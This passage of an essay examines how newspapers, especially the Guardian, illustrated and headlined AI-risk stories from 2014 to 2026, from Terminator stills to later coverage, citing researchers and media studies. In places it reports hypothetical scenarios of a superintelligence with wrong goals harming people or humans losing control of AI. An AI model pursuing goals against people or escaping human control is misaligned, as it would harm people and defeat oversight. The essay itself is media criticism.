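Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, spent some of the following months correcting the same impression. "Terminator always comes up," he told reporters at the United Nations that October, according to *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots warns UN of threat* (2015). He thought the Terminator was perhaps 50 years away. AzVision, an Azerbaijani news site that carried the same report, also quotes him on the nearer danger. Existing drones have a human operator, he said, and "it would take very little"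 to replace the operator with a computer. *Should Robots Have a License to Kill?*, Christopher Intagliata's item for Scientific American, opens with Schwarzenegger's line "I'll be back" and then quotes Walsh as saying "We are not talking about Terminator."

Other pictures were available. A report by the news agency AFP, *No sci-fi joke* (2015), ran on the science site Phys.org with a photograph of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of pressure groups, at its London launch in 2013. This photograph is duller than one of a Terminator, but it shows a real event and concerns the right subject.

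### The headlines on the weapons letter

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Media Coverage on Killer Robots* (2015), compiled by Robert Pattillo, an intern at Human Rights Watch, lists 1,821 articles, 594 of them in English. Dozens of the entries are copies of the same agency reports, so fewer editors made a decision about the story than the total suggests. The list includes headlines but not pictures, so it can be used to compare the Guardian's wording with that of other outlets, but not its images.

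| Outlet | Headline, 27–28 July 2015 |
|---|---|
| The Guardian | Musk, Wozniak and Hawking urge ban on warfare AI and autonomous weapons |
| The New York Times | Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking Among Hundreds to Urge Ban on Military Robots |
| BBC | AI: Scientists fear robotic weapons |
| Financial Times | Tech leaders warn of killer robot arms race |
| TechRadar | Rise of the machines: Hawking and Musk warn of AI arms race |
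| BuzzFeed | Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking Want To Save Us From The Terminators |
| The Register | Hawking, Musk, Woz (and Riley): ROBOTS will KILL US ALL |

The Guardian's headline is among the most sober. It doesn't mention robots, and it states what the signatories wanted. Its main weakness, which most of the others share, is that it names three celebrities and none of the AI researchers who led the effort. CNET, which Popular Science had criticised in January, also wrote a plain headline about experts who wanted to ban autonomous weapons. By contrast, the American blog Informed Comment printed the letter in full under the headline *Ban real-life Terminator Robots! So say Hawking, Wozniak, Musk, Chomsky* (2015), although the signatories had not mentioned the Terminator.

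The researchers had less cause to complain about "killer robots", because the campaign itself used that name for the weapons. Walsh's own article for The Conversation ran under the headline "Open letter: we must stop killer robots before they are built". The phrase is accurate if drones count as robots, but few people who hear it think of drones.

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, made this criticism of his colleagues at the Buenos Aires conference, on a panel about who speaks for AI. In *Don't think of a Killer Robot*, Kambhampati (2015) complained that much of the public debate had become one about "stopping evil AI". He said the press had gone from calling AI a disappointment to saying it would take over so quickly that it gave him whiplash. He partly blamed worried outsiders and "over-the-top reporting". But he also thought AI researchers were "complicit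 to a certain extent", and gave as an example how much of the conference coverage had been about autonomous weapons.

Kambhampati's title is a joke about framing, since anyone who hears "don't think of a killer robot" thinks of one. It also describes Walsh's difficulty at the United Nations well. Kambhampati wanted researchers to talk more about AI's benefits and stop merely reacting to the press. The next year's conference theme would be "Human-Aware AI", although he admitted that a theme about stopping the risks would have suited the media better.

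This was an argument about priorities, and Walsh and Russell could have answered that a weapon that might be only years away deserved the attention. Like Kambhampati, they feared harm to the field. Their letter warned that AI weapons could cause a "major public backlash" against the whole field, while he thought that talk about weapons was already doing damage.

### "Robot panic peaked in 2015"

At the end of December the Observer published an article by Charles Arthur that looked back on the year's alarm. The headline of *Robot panic peaked in 2015* (2015) also asked where AI would go next, and the standfirst asked how to make sure that machines are "friends rather than foes". The opening is mostly about unemployment, and moves from Deep Blue's 1997 defeat of the chess champion Garry Kasparov to *Humans*, and then to Martin Ford, who wrote *Rise of the Robots* and found it hard to imagine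 a new industry that would create millions of jobs. A line displayed with the article still used the language of a robot uprising, saying that hairdressers and surgeons should survive "the robot insurgency".

Arthur then turned to killer robots. In the passage that e-flux Conversations' *Is panic over robots and artificial intelligence justified?* reproduces, he quoted warnings from Hawking, Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. He summed up Bostrom as arguing that a self-improving AI could enslave or kill people "if it wanted to", and replied that there was "no sign so far" of intelligent killer robots. He also quoted a reviewer, Edward Moore Geist, who thought Bostrom was trying to solve a problem that "probably does not exist".

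Geist's doubt is a real objection to Bostrom, but the absence of killer robots is not, and "if it wanted to" suggests a grudge that Bostrom's machine doesn't have. By the end of 2015, the film's version of the danger had spread from the pictures to the text of an article meant to calm people down.

It is hard to test whether the panic had peaked. In *‘The Robots are Coming!’* (2017), Paul Atkinson, a design historian at Sheffield Hallam University, listed 34 significant articles on AI from what he called a quick look at about 18 months of the Guardian and the Observer. Six date from 2015, 23 from 2016 and five from early 2017. He wrote that most of the coverage he had seen, in these papers and elsewhere, expressed serious concern about what AI could do to society. He gives no matching figure for the first half of 2015, so his list can't settle whether Arthur was right about the peak, but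 the worry clearly continued after it.

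## 2016 to 2026: how the pictures changed, and whether they affected readers

### Bostrom's children with a bomb

In June 2016 the Observer published a profile of Nick Bostrom by Tim Adams, with portraits and an illustration instead of a film still. The headline, "Artificial intelligence: 'We're like children playing with a bomb'", is at least as frightening as "Are the robots about to rise?", but the comparison to children is Bostrom's own. In *Superintelligence* he writes that a child who finds a live bomb should put it down gently and fetch an adult. But he says humanity is like a crowd of children who each have a trigger, and he expects one of them to press the button just to see what happens.

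So a headline can alarm people and still be faithful to its source. This one put the claim in quotation marks, which showed readers that it was somebody's opinion. It also correctly attributed the danger to the immaturity of the people holding the bomb rather than to the bomb, which has no wishes. The comparison leaves out the machine's intelligence, since bombs don't make plans, but Bostrom chose to leave it out. The standfirst was less accurate. It called the threat "sentient machines", although Bostrom's argument doesn't require a machine to feel anything.

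The Observer had used a Terminator image two years earlier to illustrate a similar profile of a comparable figure, Ray Kurzweil. Two profiles are too few to show that the paper had changed its policy, but they show that it could illustrate such articles without a Terminator.

### Tegmark's complaint

Max Tegmark, the physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, objected to the pictures that summer. In the institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, he wrote that many AI researchers roll their eyes at the headline "Stephen Hawking warns that rise of robots may be disastrous for mankind". He complained that articles like that typically come with "an evil-looking robot carrying a weapon". The page is undated, but according to the institute's *FLI August, 2016 Newsletter* (2016), Tegmark created it for a talk at a conference in Berkeley that month.

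Tegmark thought such articles combined mistakes about consciousness, evil and robots. A driverless car that hits you does the same damage whether or not it has experiences. Harm doesn't require malice either. People who build a hydroelectric dam don't hate the ants whose hill they flood, and a superintelligence with the wrong goals could treat people in the same way. Tegmark used the example of a heat-seeking missile, which pursues a target, to answer readers who say machines can't have goals. He agreed with Bostrom that a machine wouldn't need a robot body, and thought an internet connection would be enough.

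The Terminator stills in the Guardian and Observer fit Tegmark's description well, though he blamed "scaremongering tabloids" and named neither paper. He also suggested that press coverage had misled experts about one another's views. A sceptic who knew Bill Gates's views only from a British tabloid might think Gates expected superintelligence soon, and someone who knew the AI researcher Andrew Ng's views only from his joke about overpopulation on Mars might wrongly conclude that Ng didn't care about safety. This is plausible, but Tegmark offered no evidence of how often it happened.

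He overstated the case against worrying about armed robots. His institute had helped to organise the weapons letter a year before, and the same page lists lethal autonomous weapons among the questions worth arguing about. Its reading list also recommends an e-book with a "Terminator" scenario "that's more plausible than the movie version".

On 30 August the Guardian ran an article by Olivia Solon. *The Rise of Robots* (2016), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, Stuart Russell's new research group at Berkeley, gives its headline as "The Rise of Robots: Forget Evil AI – the Real Risk is Far More Insidious". The headline went about halfway to Tegmark's position, since it dismissed evil AI but still referred to the rise of robots.

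### Hawking's speech in Cambridge

On 19 October 2016 Stephen Hawking opened the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a £10 million research institute in Cambridge. The Guardian's headline was "Stephen Hawking: AI will be 'either best or worst thing' for humanity".

According to the transcript in the University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*, Hawking said that the rise of powerful AI would be one or the other, and added, "We do not yet know which." He hoped that AI could help end disease and poverty and undo some of the damage that industry has done to nature. He then warned of autonomous weapons, new ways for the few to oppress the many, and economic disruption. He also said that AI might one day develop "a will of its own" that conflicts with ours. This last danger is the closest to the films, and an editor could have used it to justify a Terminator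 picture.

Others quoted the speech less fairly. ShortList's headline, *Stephen Hawking believes A.I. could be the worst thing to happen*, kept only the bad half, and the text beneath it advised readers to "run for the hills", although the article quoted both halves. The university's summary also added drama by opening with the claim that AI could "hasten the end of human civilisation as we know it". Hawking had said that creating AI could be the biggest event in the history of our civilisation and might also be the last.

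### Fewer Terminators, according to LeCun

Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI research laboratory, thought the pictures were improving by 2017. *Facebook's AI head wants us to stop worrying about Terminators*, an article on the entertainment site The A.V. Club, quotes him as saying "It was always Terminator, 100 percent," but he said people now saw less of it. The A.V. Club agreed, joking that some articles used *Blade Runner 2049* or *The Matrix* instead.

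LeCun was exaggerating about the past, as Adams's profile shows. It is harder to tell whether he was right about the trend, because the number of articles about AI was growing so quickly. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) cites a study by Brantner and Saurwein in which about 40% of mentions of AI between 1991 and 2018 came from the final year. Terminators could therefore have become a smaller share of the pictures even as readers saw more of them.

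The Guardian was still using Terminator pictures in 2018, when it put a still from *Terminator Salvation* on an interview with Nigel Shadbolt, the professor who had played down general intelligence in its 2015 feature. In the interview, Shadbolt called the robot uprising a Hollywood fantasy. An editor could argue that the picture showed what he was talking about, which is a better defence than the paper had for the still on the research letter. But that defence only works for people who read far enough to learn that Shadbolt was dismissing the idea, since anyone who saw only the picture would have taken the interview for another warning.

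Headlines had the same problem. In 2019 the Guardian ran an article headlined "Can we stop robots outsmarting humanity?" The blog post *A dangerously misleading title about robots* (2019) praised the article but objected to the word "robots". The blogger wrote that robots are just software in a box that looks more or less like a body. "Outsmarting" was an improvement on "rising", because it names the quality that Stuart Armstrong had said people should worry about.

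### The researchers complain again

When the sixth Terminator film, *Dark Fate*, came out later in 2019, BBC News' *Why Terminator* collected AI researchers' reactions. Neil Lawrence, who had written about "creeping AI" in 2015, said he assumed stories with Terminator stills were clickbait. Joanna Bryson of the University of Bath said she skipped over the pictures as she would an advert. She wanted journalists to show the cubicles of the people who build AI, because the press treated AI like something "dug out of the ground or found on Mars".

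Most of them were making Bart Selman's objection, that superintelligence was remote, rather than Tegmark's. Edward Grefenstette of Facebook called the dangers of general AI "an unrealistic prospect". Yoshua Bengio, who still suspected that machines might not get much beyond human intelligence, said that the best systems of the day couldn't control the body of a mouse. His argument has dated badly, and by 2023 he was publicly warning about extinction. Bryson's point about the cubicles has held up better because it doesn't depend on a forecast.

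Lawrence and Bryson did see some use in the film. Lawrence thought it might make people consider what future wars would look like, and Bryson was glad to have them thinking about autonomous weapons. The BBC used Terminator pictures in its own article and ended by asking readers whether they would have clicked without one, but it gave no figures that would answer the question.

### What to use instead

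*AI = shiny humanoid robots*, part of the AI Myths website, which corrects misconceptions about AI, advises editors not to use a picture of a humanoid robot unless the article is explicitly about humanoid robots. All the Terminator stills discussed so far break this rule, including the one on the weapons letter. The site also mocks pictures of robots typing on keyboards, since a computer program doesn't need fingers. Its more serious complaint is about who appears in these pictures. Beth Singler, an anthropologist, collected 79 versions of the stock image in which a human hand reaches out to a robot's. The human hand was white in all 79 and male in 78.

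Better Images of AI, a non-profit project, supplies replacements from its own picture library. In *Visuals of AI in the military domain*, a post on the project's blog, Nadibaidze (2024) argued that the usual pictures of autonomous weapons as robots that turn on their makers make that outcome look inevitable and hide the decisions of the people who develop and use the weapons. She also cited Russell's objection that the Terminator makes the subject look like a future concern when armies are already using the technology.

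Nadibaidze found that many outlets had switched to photographs of soldiers, drones and fighter jets, and that some of those still using a robot said in the caption that killer robots don't look like this. The new pictures also have drawbacks. Many come from the US Department of Defense, because its photographs are free, and they tend to show training exercises rather than real wars. Abstract blue backgrounds may be too soothing. Robot imagery also appeared outside journalism, including a cut-out of a metallic robot that diplomats saw on arriving at a conference on regulating autonomous weapons in Vienna in April 2024.

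Nadibaidze's advice suits the weapons letter, whose signatories feared what people would do with cheap drones. It suits Bostrom's argument less well, because she treats the story in which humans lose control as a distraction from human choices, while for Bostrom losing control is the danger and would follow from choices people are making now. A photograph of programmers in cubicles would be accurate for his argument too, but it wouldn't show why anyone was worried.

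### The Guardian in 2025 and 2026

The Guardian's print edition of 2 December 2025 used pictures much like the ones Bryson had asked for. Booth (2025), in *'Ultimate risk'*, interviewed Jared Kaplan, chief scientist of the AI company Anthropic, who said humanity would have to decide by 2030 whether to let AI systems train themselves to become more powerful. The photographs were of Kaplan and of San Francisco, where the company is based. One carries a Guardian credit, so the paper apparently had its own picture of Kaplan. The headline, "'Ultimate risk': AI pioneer warns of danger of humans losing control", is alarming, but it quotes Kaplan and describes what he said.

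Other headlines from 2025 also reported people's claims and did not mention robots. In October, *Experts call for bar on building of superintelligent AI systems* (Milmo, 2025) reported a statement whose signatories included the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. Unlike the newspaper's headline on the weapons letter, the print headline began with the experts, and only the text mentioned the celebrities.

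In later stories, nuclear comparisons partly replaced references to the films. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (May 2025) reported that Tegmark wanted companies to make calculations like those physicists made before the first nuclear test. His own calculation had put the probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat at 90%. On 9 September 2026, the Guardian asked, "Will it kill off humanity?" According to the news aggregator AInauten, the summary also asked about a "Chornobyl-sized catastrophe" and a greater than 10% chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade.

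The last of these questions is as lurid as anything from 2014, but the newspaper didn't invent it. Franzen (2026) recounts in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had just given the same estimate. The alarming line about the children with the bomb also came from a named person in the field.

These examples are better evidence about the Guardian's headlines than about its pictures, since Booth's interview is only one case. They don't rule out a robot on some other page. Other publications were still using robots. The Week's *Could regulations reduce the risk from Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) had a robot hand typing on a laptop, one of the clichés that AI Myths mocks. Franzen's article for VentureBeat, an American technology site, had a robot staring at knives, although it argued that we should worry more about people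 using AI to hurt other people. In 2015 an editor could say that the picture library had nothing better, but by 2026 an editor could have any picture that could be described. VentureBeat had made its robot picture with OpenAI's image generator.

### Did the pictures affect readers?

Critics of the stills usually assume that they affected readers. The BBC's article compared *Terminator* with *Jaws*, which gave many people the wrong idea about sharks. But that comparison is about watching a whole film, and a still above a news story is much less exposure. Most British adults in 2015 had probably come across the Terminator long before they saw one in the Guardian. Any test of the stills would have to separate the newspaper's effect from the earlier effect of the films, for instance by giving randomly chosen readers the same article with a Terminator, a portrait or no picture.

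Experiments on other topics give some idea of how the stories might have affected readers. Ullrich Ecker and colleagues (2014), in *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines*, had people read whole articles under headlines that were either fair or slightly misleading. In one article, burglaries had risen by 0.2% in the past year but fallen by 10% over the decade, and the misleading headline mentioned only the rise. Misleading headlines on factual articles worsened people's memory of the details. When opinion pieces had misleading headlines, people remembered the text but drew worse conclusions from it.

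This result applies most directly to headlines such as the Guardian's in October 2014, which left out Musk's "probably". It suggests that a careful article doesn't fully correct the impression left by a careless headline, even for people who read to the end. It is less relevant to "Are the robots about to rise?", which is a question and partly a joke.

The nearest evidence on pictures is an older experiment, *Effects of Photographs in News-Magazine Reports on Issue Perception* (Dolf Zillmann, Rhonda Gibson and Stephanie Sargent, 1999). People read balanced reports with photographs that favoured one side, and their view of the issue shifted towards that side. But those photographs appeared to show examples of what the report described. Readers know that the Terminator is a film character and may discount him for that reason. I expect Terminator pictures to have some effect on what people imagine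 when they read "AI risk", and a smaller one on how likely they think it is, but neither experiment measured this.

Language that makes AI sound human also doesn't always have the effect critics fear. Ryazanov and colleagues mention a study by Inie and others (2024), which found that such language doesn't necessarily make the public trust a technology more.

### Is the press biased towards fear?

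Researchers have studied the tone of the coverage much more than its effects. Most of the work that Ryazanov and colleagues reviewed found that articles about AI were positive overall, with a slight negative trend over time. Colin Garvey and Chandler Maskal (2020) tested the complaint about fearmongering with sentiment analysis, in which software scores how positive or negative the words are. They concluded in their paper's title that sentiment analysis "does not support claims of negative bias". Ryazanov and colleagues object that the methods in such studies are often opaque, which makes the scores hard to interpret. Many of the larger studies also rely heavily on the New York Times.

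A bigger problem here is that sentiment software analyses only the text, not the pictures. The 2014 profile of Kurzweil, an optimist, could have scored as positive even with a picture of the Terminator above it.

Ryazanov and colleagues collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 popular news sites, including the Guardian's, published in the six months before and the six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. They used software to label the situations described in each sentence, such as a warning or a person at risk. The share of articles with at least one label related to danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%.

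Two people also read 400 of the sentences with such labels, half from before the release and half from after. One judged that AI was the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones; the other's figures were 31% and 67.5%. The researchers had picked these sentences because they were about danger, so the percentages don't measure how much of all coverage was frightening.

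The study can't show that the press was biased, either. Newspapers would also write more about danger if the danger had grown, and much of the increase came from specific problems such as fraud and cheating in exams. Ryazanov and colleagues collected no pictures, and their earliest article appeared more than five years after the last of the 2014–2016 stories. One of their findings does bring the old Terminator stills to mind, though. Sentences about very broad or unspecified threats from AI rose from 13% to 28% of the danger sentences by one reader's count, and from 16% to 30.5% by the other's.
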